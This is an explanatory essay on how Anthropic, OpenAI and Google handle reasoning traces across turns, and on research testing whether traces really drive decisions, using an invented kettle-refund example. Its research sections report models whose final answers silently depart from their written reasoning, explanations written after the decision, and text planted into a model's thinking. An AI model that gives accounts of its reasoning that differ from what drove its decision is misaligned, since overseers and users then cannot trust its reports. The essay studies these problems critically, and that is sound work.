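Whether the API keeps reasoning after a turn ends depends on the model. By default, it keeps reasoning from all earlier turns for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and every Fable and Mythos model. For older models, it keeps a turn's reasoning only until the user sends a new message, then removes it even if the software sends it back. The tool calls, their results and the model's replies stay. Developers can also clear old reasoning for models that keep it by default, since long traces take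 up space in the context.

Changing models partway through a conversation can also remove reasoning. On Anthropic's own API, Fable 5.1 can read reasoning blocks from Opus 5.5, but not the reverse. Suppose the shop uses Fable 5.1 to decide on refunds and Opus 5.5 to answer follow-up questions. When the customer asks why the shop made an exception, Opus 5.5 receives the approval without the reasoning behind it.

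### Preserved thinking

On its newest models, Anthropic also checks that nothing before the reasoning has changed. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API compares the instructions, tools and earlier messages with those in place when the model wrote the reasoning block. If they differ, the API rejects the request with an error, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected reasoning removed. In that case, the API removes the first block that fails the check and every later one, and the model answers without them. The API can report which blocks it dropped.

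Anthropic says the rule is meant to prevent distillation, which here means using a stronger model's outputs to train another model without permission. It argues that the resulting model can gain dangerous capabilities without the original's safeguards against misuse such as help with cyberattacks. The rule presumably protects Anthropic's commercial position too. It applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

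Ordinary software can break the rule by accident. Anthropic gives the example of a program that puts the current time into the main instructions on every call. The shop might make a similar mistake by changing "delivered" to "returned" in the earlier customer record once the kettle arrives back. Either edit invalidates all the reasoning after it. Adding new information at the end of the conversation is fine, so the shop should leave the old record alone and append a message about the return.

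Long conversations are harder to handle because developers often replace the oldest messages with a summary. If the developer's software writes the summary itself but keeps recent reasoning word for word, that reasoning fails the check. The software can instead summarise the whole conversation and start again from that summary, without any of the old reasoning. Anthropic says that this works about as well as more elaborate methods for most workloads. But the model then has access only to what the summary includes about its earlier reasoning. A summary such as "approved refund, three days late" omits the role that the customer's loyalty played in the decision.

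A request can succeed without the earlier reasoning, but Anthropic warns that dropping reasoning blocks can significantly increase the number of tokens the model writes. The model may be redoing some of the lost reasoning.

The check also interferes with the experiment that holds the trace constant and changes only the customer record. Where preserved thinking applies, changing the record causes an error or removes the trace that follows it. The experiment therefore requires a model whose reasoning the experimenter can read and control.

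Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read a reasoning block only in the account that created it or a linked one. Anthropic points out that reasoning may contain private information, and this restriction protects that information if a transcript leaks. It also prevents an outside auditor who receives the shop's transcript from having the model reread the reasoning in the auditor's own account.

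### OpenAI's reasoning items

OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, packages each stretch of reasoning as a "reasoning item". The developer can let OpenAI store these items, then refer to the previous response by its identifier in the next request. Otherwise, OpenAI returns the items with the reasoning encrypted, and the developer's software sends them back with its next request. This option suits organisations that don't allow OpenAI to keep their data. According to OpenAI, the server decrypts the reasoning in memory, uses it to generate the next response and discards it without writing it to disk.

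OpenAI has changed how its models use reasoning from earlier turns. In 2025, it told developers that its models were trained to perform best without that reasoning, so the API discarded it after each turn. The exception was a tool call, where the reasoning had to be passed back because the turn was still in progress. As of late 2026, OpenAI describes two modes. In "current_turn", the model can use only the reasoning from the current turn, while in "all_turns" it can also use earlier reasoning. Models older than GPT-5.6 use "current_turn", and the GPT-5.6 family uses "all_turns" by default. GPT-6.1 Sol also supports "all_turns". Each response reports which mode was in effect, so developers can check.

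The mode only matters if the reasoning is available. The software still has to return the old items or point to a stored conversation, and OpenAI sometimes removes items, partly as a safeguard against distillation. It removes them when the software switches to another family of models or to a less capable model in the same family. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also removes them when the software inserts or edits text before the reasoning, or changes the identifier showing which end user the request is for.

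This resembles Anthropic's rule, with two differences. Deleting a whole earlier message invalidates any later reasoning on Anthropic's API, but does not by itself cause OpenAI to remove the reasoning. When text has been changed, Anthropic's API returns an error by default, while OpenAI's removes the reasoning item and continues. The error alerts the developer to the problem, but a developer using OpenAI's API could easily miss the loss if they don't inspect the list of removed items.

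### Google's signatures and gpt-oss

Google attaches an encrypted "thought signature" to parts of a Gemini model's output. Google's *Thought signatures* gives the example of a user who wants a taxi booked for two hours before a flight if the flight is delayed. Gemini calls a tool to check the flight, which is delayed until noon. The software calling the Gemini API returns that result with the first signature, and Gemini calls a second tool to book a taxi for 10 a.m. When the software reports the booking to Gemini, it has to send back both tool calls with their signatures.

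With Gemini 3, leaving out a required signature during the current turn causes an error. The API does not check signatures from earlier turns, but Google still recommends returning them, including those attached to ordinary text replies, and warns that performance may suffer otherwise. Google's official libraries return signatures automatically when developers use the standard chat history, so developers who manage the history with their own code are more likely to lose the reasoning.

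Anyone can download OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and run them on their own machines, where they can read the raw reasoning without a provider's server hiding or removing it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to keep the reasoning through any tool calls until the model gives its final answer, then drop it from the next turn, though the tool calls can stay. Developers can save a copy of the reasoning first, which makes later checks much easier. OpenAI advises against showing the raw reasoning to end users because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's private instructions.

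### What the model can reread when a user asks "why?"

The customer replies to the approval, "Why did you make an exception for me?" This starts a new turn, so the model may no longer have the reasoning it used. The table shows the normal behaviour, assuming the software returns everything it should and does not change models or edit the history.

| System | Reasoning during a tool-using turn | Reasoning after the user's next message |
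|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Kept | Kept by default |
| Earlier Claude Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku up to 4.5 | Kept | Discarded |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family | Kept | Kept by default |
| OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 | Kept | Discarded |
| Gemini 3 | Kept; a missing signature causes an error | Google recommends returning it but does not require it |
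| gpt-oss | Kept by the developer's software | Discarded if the developer follows OpenAI's instructions |

If the reasoning is no longer in the context, the model draws its explanation from p(s | x, c, t, d) instead of p(s | x, r₁, c, t, r₂, d). It has the rules, the request, the lookup, the record and the approval, but so does anyone reading the visible conversation. It can offer a sensible reason for approving the refund, but it has no record of the reason it wrote at the time.

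The model also has to recompute its internal states for the approval from the remaining text, so those states no longer contain any information from the reasoning. Sarkar's argument that a later explanation is just another execution of the model is strongest in this case.

If the reasoning is still in the context, the model can use it but doesn't have to. The customer may not be able to get a copy, since Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in a reply. The answer to "why?" may be fluent and confident in all these cases, so its wording doesn't show whether the model had the trace. The shop could reduce the uncertainty by having the model explain its decision in the same turn, while the reasoning is still in the context, and saving that explanation for later questions.

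## Tests of whether the reasoning trace determines the decision

A model that has its reasoning in the context may still decide without relying on it. Experimenters test this by changing the trace and checking whether the decision changes too. Most commercial services do not let them read or edit the raw reasoning, so much of the evidence comes from open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

### Four ways to interfere with a trace

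In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the trace short, inserted a mistake, paraphrased the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. Later researchers have built on these four interventions. The table applies each one to the kettle request, assuming that the model approves the refund when the trace is unchanged.

| Intervention | Kettle example | If the model still approves | If the model now refuses |
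|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | Stop after "the request is three days late" | It did not need the later sentences | The later sentences contributed |
| Mistake | Change "three days late" to "thirty days late" | It ignored the step or noticed the mistake | The decision depends on the step |
| Paraphrase | "The customer missed the deadline by three days" | The meaning was enough | The exact wording mattered in a way a reader would miss |
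| Filler | A row of dots of the same length | It did not need the words | The words mattered |

An unchanged decision often has two explanations. A model that still approves after reading "thirty days late" may have ignored the trace, or it may have checked the customer record and found that the number was wrong. The filler test also needs a comparison with an immediate answer, because even a row of dots gives the model more positions at which to compute. If dots improve its decisions, the cause is the extra computation, not the words.

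The model approves the kettle refund in only 62% of runs, so one refusal after an edit could easily be due to chance. The shop would have to compare approval rates over many runs with and without the edit.

### Editing the thinking and its conclusion

A reasoning model's exploratory thinking reaches its own conclusion before the model writes the final answer. An edit to that thinking can therefore fail to affect the rest of it, or can change the thinking without changing the answer. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested these possibilities separately in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, where they call the exploratory text a "thinking draft".

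In one test, the researchers inserted an altered step into the draft and checked whether the later steps and the draft's conclusion followed from it. In the kettle example, they might insert "The shop makes exceptions only for faulty goods" and see whether the model goes on to favour a refusal. In the other test, they altered the reasoning at the end of the draft and checked whether the final answer matched the new conclusion. For instance, they might change "An exception seems reasonable" to "An exception would be unfair to other customers, so refuse".

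Xiong and colleagues tested six reasoning models and found that only some of the steps inserted into the reasoning trace influenced what followed. The final answers also often differed from the trace's conclusion. This mismatch is the bigger problem for anyone reading the trace to learn about the decision, because they would take its conclusion to be the decision.

A decision that doesn't match the trace can still be correct. If three sentences favour approving a refund and an edited fourth concludes "refuse", a careful model should detect the contradiction and, ideally, report it in its visible answer. A model that silently overrides the trace's conclusion may make the right decision about the refund, but its trace is a poor record of how it reached that decision.

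### Forced answers

Cutting the trace at one place shows whether the model needed the rest. Cutting it after every sentence shows how the answer develops. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this in three steps:

1. The model writes a complete trace, which the researchers split into sentences R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ.
2. For each i from 0 to n, they give the model the input and the first i sentences. They then add the marker that ends its thinking and the opening words of an answer, so that the model has to answer immediately.
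3. They record this forced answer as Aᵢ. A₀ is the answer without any reasoning, and Aₙ is the answer after the whole trace.

In the notation used for the kettle, Aᵢ comes from p(d | x, R₁, …, Rᵢ). The full sequence A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ is the answer trajectory. The last switch is the last place where two neighbouring answers differ:

t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁

If the answer never changes, t* is −1 by convention. Here is an invented trajectory for the kettle request.

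| i | Sentence just added | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Approve |
| 1 | "The limit is 30 days and this is day 33, so the request is three days late." | Refuse |
| 2 | "The rules allow exceptions." | Refuse |
| 3 | "Three days is a short delay, and the customer is long-standing." | Approve |
| 4 | "An exception seems reasonable." | Approve |

The answer switches twice. The last switch is between A₂ and A₃, so t* is 2, and only the fourth sentence comes after the decision has settled. Someone who compared only the first and last answers would conclude that the trace made no difference, even though the answer changed to a refusal partway through.

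Forced answers often flip briefly and then revert. Datta and colleagues treat these flips as noise and also report smoothed results, in which a new answer counts only after it has persisted for several sentences. Smoothing makes long trajectories easier to read, but it can remove real hesitation. If a new answer had to persist for three sentences, the smoothed kettle trajectory would be "approve" throughout.

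The main results are for Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model. Averaged over four kinds of task, its answer changed in only 32% of cases, and about 760 tokens of reasoning followed the last switch. These averages hide large differences between the tasks. Each pair of figures in this table gives the unsmoothed value first, then the smoothed one.

| Task | Traces with at least one switch | Tokens after the last switch | Accuracy lost by answering at once |
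|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 41%; 33% | 555; 867 | 14.6 points |
| Maths problems with short numerical answers | 81%; 77% | 847; 1,193 | 60.3 points |
| Writing a search query | 47%; 37% | 148; 107 | Not measured as accuracy |
| Choosing a tool | 2%; 1% | 647; 856 | None measurable |

The paper's title is wrong for the maths problems, where the answer changed in about four out of five traces and accuracy was 60 points lower without any reasoning. The title fits tool choice much better. When the model had to pick one tool from a list, it almost always picked the same one before writing any reasoning as after finishing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was less consistent. At its high reasoning setting, it changed its choice at least once in 13% of traces, or 4% after smoothing.

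The token counts behind the 760-token average appear to include only traces in which the answer changed. In tool selection, 98% of the unsmoothed traces had no switch. If those were included, nearly all the reasoning would come after the decision, but the reported share is 41%. If only traces with a switch were counted, the smoothed tool-selection figure of 856 tokens comes from about a dozen traces, yet it seems to have the same weight in the average as the figure for each other task.

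The researchers counted two search queries as the same if a separate model judged them similar enough. The model being tested sampled each query afresh, so some of the apparent changes may be new wording that the added sentence did not cause.

Datta and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict whether the current forced answer would match the final one. Stopping when the probe was confident saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on multiple-choice questions and 1.3 points on maths. The percentages suggest that the maths test set had only 78 problems, so 1.3 points is a single problem. Stopping at random also saved about 500 tokens on the multiple-choice questions, but it lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

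The probe's success means that the model's internal state contains some information about whether more reasoning will change the answer. Developers can use this information to cut costs. But it doesn't show that the model had finished deciding in any stronger sense, because the researchers trained the probe on forced answers, so its results depend on the same assumptions as the forced-answer method.

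### Decisions that settle late

Forced answers can also separate a decision from the beliefs behind it. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

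The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against opponents that followed fixed strategies. It saw the results of the last ten rounds but not the opponent's strategy. The researchers stopped it after each sentence of its trace and measured two sets of probabilities, one for the type of opponent and one for cooperating or defecting.

| Opponent's strategy | Where the belief about the opponent settled (median) | Probability of the best action before reasoning | After reasoning |
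|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% of the way through the trace | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Always cooperate | 40% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Choose at random | 67% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Cooperate until the model defects, then always defect | 82% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Copy the model's last move | 88% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The choice of action settled much later than most of these beliefs, at a median of 98% of the way through the trace. This is quite unlike the tool choices in Datta's study. Reasoning also moved the probability of the best action by 0.36 to 0.60, so the model was not just explaining a choice it had already made.

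The 98% may exaggerate the difference, though. Datta and colleagues recorded only which answer ranked first, whereas Tirapongprasert and colleagues tracked how long the probabilities took to settle at their final values. A rise from 0.90 to 0.97 near the end of a trace could delay the settling point in the second study without counting as a switch in the first. In one round against an opponent who always cooperated, the probability of defecting rose sharply soon after the midpoint and stayed high until the end.

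Against all five opponents, a shift in the model's belief predicted a later shift in its action better than the reverse. This fits a model working out who it is playing and then choosing a move, but something else could be driving both belief and action.

A trace can also determine a decision for the worse, as in the last row. The model should have cooperated with an opponent who copied its last move, but reasoning halved the probability that it would. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying the opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the trace and then argued itself out of it. The trace would be very useful to someone auditing such a decision, because it contains the step where the model went wrong.

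The trace was still only part of the process. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that estimates which words a model's internal state makes it more likely to write, even if it never writes them. In one round, words such as "exploit" appeared in this readout 605 tokens before the trace mentioned exploitation. Across the games, most of the words the researchers tracked never appeared in the trace of the round concerned. They did not test whether suppressing these concepts changed the model's move, so the concepts may have influenced the decision or merely accompanied it. The study covers only one fairly small model.

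### Replacing the trace before an action

A stronger test of dependence is to give the model a complete but wrong trace. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* with a driving model that takes a camera image, writes its reasoning and issues a command such as "turn right". One task was navigating underground car parks. The researchers kept the image and the model the same but replaced the trace with one that described a right-turn exit sign and concluded "turn right", regardless of what was in front of the car.

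The model's F1 score, a measure of how often it gives the right command, fell from 72.14 to 11.84 out of 100. In a second version, the researchers kept the model's own description of the scene but swapped the direction words, such as "left" for "right", and the score fell to 16.80. The Thought Injection experiments, in which researchers plant text in a model's thinking, also show that traces can alter answers.

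Lin and colleagues' second test doesn't establish their conclusion that the model follows the reasoning rather than just copying words, because both kinds of false trace state the decision. The edited traces include sentences such as "the navigation decision is to turn right", and a model that only copied that sentence would do just as badly as one that followed the reasoning. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers could change the description of the sign, remove the sentence that states the decision and see which way the car turns.

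The path-planning results suggest a more limited influence. In that task, the model had to predict the next positions of the car, and the traces gave the general direction but not the coordinates. The fixed false trace raised the average error from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, and swapping the direction words raised it to 1.88. The model apparently took the detailed positions mostly from the image. (The direction swap also affected fewer traces in this task, because they did not always contain a direction word.)

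The researchers also reversed the order, so that the model gave the command first and explained it afterwards. The results for car-park navigation were:

| Training and use | F1 score |
|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 73.49 |
| Reason, then act | 72.14 |
| Act, then explain | 74.50 |
| Trained on both orders, reasoning first in use | 71.71 |
| Trained on both orders, acting first in use | 74.04 |

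The models in the second and third rows differ in both training and output order, so both could contribute to the difference in their results. The last two rows use the same model in both orders, and acting first was still better by 2.3 points. The gain therefore comes at least partly from leaving the trace out of the decision.

Acting first also did better than reasoning first with a robot arm, succeeding in 69.2% of trials compared with 67.1%. Here the order of training differed as well. A model trained without written reasoning succeeded in 62.0% of trials. The improvement over that model suggests that learning to write explanations can make a model better at the task even if it never reads one before acting.

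Reasoning first did help the weakest driving model, raising its navigation score from 63.73 to 68.89. Shorter, more relevant traces brought the strongest model to 73.85, slightly above its score without reasoning, so poor traces probably caused part of the harm from reasoning first. The driving data are private. Driving decisions are also quick and visual, and often just a few tokens long, whereas a refund depends on written rules and a written record, so putting the considerations into words is less likely to lose information.

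A model may drive better if it acts before it reasons, but an explanation produced after the decision cannot have caused it. When the model reasons first, the trace affects the command, even if it describes a sign that isn't there.

### Where the answer looks in the trace

Researchers can also examine how the model reads the trace, without editing it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, measured attention from answer tokens to trace tokens in three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using school maths problems. The answers were short written solutions, not just numbers.

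When a solution was correct, the model's attention usually moved forward through the trace as it wrote the answer, and kept returning to a few important places, such as the conditions of the problem, the plan and the conclusion. When a solution was wrong, attention was more scattered. Three people judged whether 200 solutions from one model showed the orderly pattern, and agreed on all but three. They found it in 159 of 171 correct solutions and 3 of 26 incorrect ones.

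This association is strong, but part of it has a simple explanation. If the answer retells the solution in the same order as the trace, later parts of the answer will attend to later parts of the trace. A tidy trace is easier to retell and also more likely to be correct, so the pattern could be a sign of good reasoning without helping to produce the right answer.

Chen and colleagues also adjusted the models' internal activity towards the state typical of orderly reading. Accuracy rose by up to 2.6 percentage points on the three main maths benchmarks, but ordinary versions of the adjustment, which did not use the reading pattern, produced much of the gain. For example, one model went from 85.8% to 87.5% with an ordinary adjustment and to 88.4% with the new one. The method also altered the model while it was writing the trace, so the improvement may not come from better reading.

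A model can attend to a sentence without that sentence changing the answer, so high attention does not prove influence. Lin and colleagues point this out about their own attention measurements. Chen's study is better evidence about how a final answer uses material from the trace than about whether the trace determined the result. In one of the examples, the trace reached the correct result after a long and cluttered search, but the final answer was wrong.

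### Removing one step at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, the largest comparison of models, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models on up to six tasks. After asking each model to reason step by step, they split its response into sentences. They then removed one sentence at a time, sent back the question with the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer again. They also asked the question with only one sentence included at a time.

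This gave two measures. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that produce the original answer on their own. Basu and Chakraborty combine them into a single score:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Suppose a response has six sentences. If removing either of two sentences changes the answer, necessity is 2/6. If only one sentence is enough by itself to produce the answer, sufficiency is 1/6. The score is necessity times one minus sufficiency, which is 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28. A score near 0 is interpreted as a sign that the model does not use its steps, and a score near 1 as a sign that every step matters.

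| Model | Judging film reviews: necessity; sufficiency | School maths: necessity; sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1%; 98.2% | 8.8%; 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8%; 91.4% | 4.8%; 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5%; 79.5% | 1.4%; 90.9% |
| Grok-4 with reasoning | 1.4%; 96.8% | 15.7%; 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8%; 44.3% | 91.3%; 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3%; 1.6% | 87.5%; 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty divide the results into three modes. Reasoning is "genuine" if it improves accuracy and individual steps matter, "scaffolding" if it improves accuracy but no particular step matters, and "decoration" if neither is true. They attribute the high scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs.

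The high scores are hard to believe. In the review task, the model had to choose between "positive" and "negative". Because every request included the review, a competent model that ignored the steps would still usually give its original answer. Yet o4-mini supposedly gave a different answer 98% of the time when it saw one step, and 91% of the time when it saw all the steps in a different order. More likely, many of these requests produced no answer that the researchers' software could read, perhaps because the model used up its token allowance on hidden reasoning. The same doubt applies to DeepSeek-R1 on maths.

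An error of this kind had already occurred in the study, when the software that extracted answers from a news-classification task picked up the wrong words from long responses. Correcting the error lowered Claude Opus's necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Kimi-K2.5 scored between 0% and 3%, depending on the prompt, when asked to judge reviews without writing out its reasoning. Guessing would give about 50%, so the score probably also reflects unreadable output, and the gains attributed to the model's reasoning may be far too large.

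Failures to read an answer would raise the measured necessity, so they can't explain the low figures for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus. Those figures are better evidence that removing one sentence rarely changes the answer. It is less clear whether the original decision depended on that sentence, because a strong model still has the question and can work out the missing step again or solve the problem from scratch. If a later sentence already states the answer, the model can repeat it.

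Necessity would also be low if there were two sufficient reasons for the same answer, such as the short delay and the customer's loyalty. Basu and Chakraborty reply that GPT-5.4's 0.1% would require at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer, which is absurd. But their formula limits necessity to at most 1/k for k routes, so 0.1% implies at most 1,000 routes, and two complete routes would bring necessity down to zero.

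It is also unclear how much the test shows about the models' real reasoning. OpenAI does not give developers access to o4-mini's raw thinking, so the researchers tested steps that the model wrote in its visible response. xAI has not published how it trained Grok-4, so the researchers inferred from the model's behaviour that its reasoning mode lacked reinforcement learning. Grok-4 therefore cannot be used as evidence that such training causes dependence on the trace.

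A smaller experiment in the study is more convincing because it changes the task and keeps the models the same. For artificial reviews with one clear cue, such as a single negative word, Claude Opus had a necessity of 3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 8%. For reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, the figures rose to 35% and 28%. When the evidence is mixed, removing one consideration can change the decision. A slightly late refund request from a loyal customer is more like the reviews with conflicting cues.

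### From an early answer to a rationalisation

If a model forced to answer partway through its trace gives the same answer as it does at the end, it would have given that answer without the later sentences. This does not show that those sentences are rationalisation.

Those sentences may have been a check. When an accountant adds up a column of figures twice, the second addition is useful even if the totals match, because a different total would have made her look for a mistake. Models do sometimes change their answers late. The DeepSeek model in the games often abandoned a correct belief about its opponent, and StartLux's model corrected far more errors by reasoning than it introduced. A trajectory without a switch can't show whether later reasoning would have caught a problem if there had been one.

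The shop could test this by keeping the first sentence of the kettle trace, adding a note to the customer record that the kettle came back broken, and letting the model finish its reasoning. If the model usually takes the note into account and decides against approval, the later reasoning works as a check, even in ordinary cases where it changes nothing. If the model still approves, the case that the later reasoning is rationalisation is much stronger.

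Forcing an early answer adds uncertainty to the test. A trace that stops after one sentence is an unusual input for a model that normally generates hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, so its answer may be a guess. A random guess matches the final answer a quarter of the time with four options and half the time with a yes-or-no decision, so some apparently early decisions will be lucky guesses. The interruption can also make a model give a different answer from the one it had already reached, so that an early decision looks late. Basu and Chakraborty's argument that their measure captures cause and effect similarly depends on the model treating the shortened trace as genuine reasoning.

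Early settling is also weak evidence that the decision is good. Datta and colleagues tested forced answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where accuracy was 5.2%. The answer never changed in 39% of those traces, so many of the stable answers must have been wrong. On problems from the 2026 AIME, where accuracy was 72.7%, the answer never changed in 27% of traces. An answer can be stable because the model knows it or because the model is stuck on a bad one.

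The most consistent finding in this work is that models' reliance on the trace varies by task. They often need it for arithmetic and for weighing conflicting evidence, but often don't for picking an obvious tool or judging a one-sided review. A model might decide to approve a refund requested on day 2 before it writes anything. If its trace then cites the 30-day rule, that could still be an accurate explanation, because the model may have applied the rule internally. For a request on day 33, the same model might depend heavily on what it writes. The shop would therefore learn very little from a test on routine requests about the borderline ones, which customers are most likely to question.

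## How the summary for the user is written and what it leaves out

What a user-facing summary can include depends on the material available to the model that writes it. The shop could produce the summary in three ways.

| Who writes it | What the writer has | What the writer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate summariser that reads the trace | The words of the trace, plus the request and decision if the shop sends them | The internal states of the model that reasoned |
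| The reasoning model, with the trace in its context | The request, trace and decision, plus internal states from its earlier work | Any guarantee that its account draws on those states |
| A model asked afterwards, without the trace | The request and the decision | The trace and the internal states behind it |

None of these writers has a record of what caused the decision. If the label "long-standing" raised the chance of approval without appearing in the trace, a summariser that reads only the trace would find no sign of it.

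A separate summariser can also change what the trace says. *MEMENTO* (2026), which teaches models to manage their own context, instructs its summariser not to invent facts, leave out facts needed later, derive new values or repair mistakes. The summariser must also keep important rejected attempts, and the summary should be about a tenth of the original length. These summaries are for the model's later use, but the ban on repairing mistakes would also be useful in summaries for users. If the kettle trace said "thirty days late" and still favoured approval, a summariser that repaired mistakes might change the figure to three and hide an error that a reviewer ought to see.

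Developers often give a model "skill" files with instructions for particular jobs, and unclear or conflicting instructions can make GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, stop early. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers a prompt that tells the model to name the file, quote the instruction that made it pause, and distinguish what the file requires from its own interpretation. A developer can easily check that the quoted sentence exists, but checking that it caused the pause would take an experiment, such as deleting the sentence and running the task again.

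A model asked afterwards to explain its decision can only guess at the reasons. The customer record contains "long-standing", so loyalty is an obvious guess, whether or not it was among the reasons in the trace.

### What Anthropic shows users

Anthropic says that the model that writes the summary is different from the one the developer called, and that the reasoning model never receives the summary.

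Developers control the output with a setting called "display", where "summarized" returns a summary and "omitted" returns an empty field. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return summaries by default, while Opus 4.7 and newer models omit them. A shop that upgraded from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 without changing this setting would stop receiving summaries but still pay for all the reasoning.

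The summary can arrive in pieces before the model's reply. The summariser therefore probably writes much of it before the model has decided, when it cannot yet pick out the points that affect the decision. On Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are also more detailed than the rest, so readers learn more about how the reasoning began than how it ended. Anthropic claims that summarisation preserves the key ideas, but gives no figure for how often it does.

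Users used to see more of Claude's reasoning. With Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic summarised only the longest thought processes, around 5% of them, and showed users the rest in full, according to the models' system card (a report published with a model), which is quoted in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*. Older descriptions of Claude as showing its full reasoning are therefore out of date.

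Some recent Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, telling the user what the model has just found and what it will do next. A beta setting called "updates" shows these while keeping the rest of the reasoning hidden. The model writes at most one update before each tool call, can skip it, and writes them less often in long chains of calls.

Even here, the user sees only a summary of the note, while the model receives the full version when the software returns the update with the next call. In the kettle case, the model might write, "Delivered 33 days ago, long-standing customer, so an exception is reasonable. Issuing the refund." The customer might see only "Delivery was 33 days ago. Issuing the refund." If the shop uses the "summarized" setting instead, its software cannot distinguish progress updates from summaries of reasoning, so it could present a progress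 update as the reason for a decision.

### What OpenAI shows users

As of mid-2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement. Developers get a summary only if they request one. Some models offer a "concise" summary and others a "detailed" one, and the "auto" setting selects the most detailed version available.

The guide's example shows how little a summary may explain. The question is "What is the capital of France?" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris." The summary is more than ten times as long as the answer and is mostly about style, including an idea to add a hint of the city's charm, which the answer leaves out. In an earlier OpenAI example, the question to o3 is about the differences between photosynthesis and cellular respiration. The summary is mostly a plan for laying out the answer and doesn't name either process.

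Both summaries use "I", so a user could mistake them for the model's own reasoning. But OpenAI says its API and ChatGPT use a summariser model, which also reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content. It recommends that developers who build chat products with gpt-oss do the same. For those models, OpenAI's format puts the raw reasoning and the summary in separate fields, so that researchers can study the reasoning while users see the summary.

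A summariser that also filters may omit a point because it is unimportant or because users are not supposed to see it. Suppose the shop's private instructions tell the model to be generous to customers who spend more than £1,000 a year. A summary that keeps those instructions private would have to omit this rule, which may have decided the case. The customer would then get an explanation about a short delay, with no sign that anything was missing.

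Sometimes no summary arrives. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported an o3 response from August 2025 with 12 empty summaries. JD42 made a similar complaint in 2026, in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. These individual reports can't show how common the fault is, but the shop's software should be able to handle an empty summary without asking another model to make one up.

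### The user and the model read different texts

With a separate summariser, the model decides with the reasoning trace in its context, but the user reads a summary instead. Suppose the summariser wrongly tells the customer that the shop made an exception because the kettle was unopened. The customer replies, "But I did open it. Do I still get the refund?" The reasoning model doesn't have the summary in its context, so it can't connect the customer's question to the summariser's error. It might treat the message as new information against the refund, even though the kettle's condition played no part in the decision.

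The shop could avoid this by adding the displayed summary to the conversation as an ordinary message, so that the model would have the text the customer read. But the model might then treat the summariser's mistakes as fact, much as Jev relied on stale summaries.

Correcting the summary would not change the decision either, because the summary was not in the model's context when it decided. If a shop employee edits "unopened" out of the explanation, the customer reads a better explanation, but the way the model decides stays the same.

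### Two measures of how well a summary matches the trace

Someone with both texts can score the summary in two ways:

- Support = supported statements in the summary ÷ all statements in the summary
- Coverage = decision-relevant points in the trace that reach the summary ÷ all decision-relevant points in the trace

Support falls when the summariser adds things, and coverage falls when it drops them. The kettle trace has five points that bear on the decision: the limit is 30 days, the request is three days late, the rules allow exceptions, three days is a short delay, and the customer is long-standing. ("An exception seems reasonable" is the conclusion, so it does not count.)

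Suppose the summary is "Your request was three days late. Our rules allow exceptions, and we made one because the delay was short and the kettle was unopened." It makes four statements about the case:

| Statement in the summary | In the trace? |
|---|---|
| The request was three days late | Yes |
| The rules allow exceptions | Yes |
| The delay was short | Yes |
| The kettle was unopened | No |

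Support is 3/4, or 75%. The summary keeps three of the trace's five points, leaving out the 30-day limit and the customer's loyalty, so coverage is 3/5, or 60%.

The shop's original summary was "We approved your refund because your request was only three days late." Both of its statements, that the request was three days late and that this was a short delay, are supported, so its support is 100%. Its coverage is only 40%. A summariser can get perfect support by writing very little, and perfect coverage by copying out the whole trace, so neither score is much use alone.

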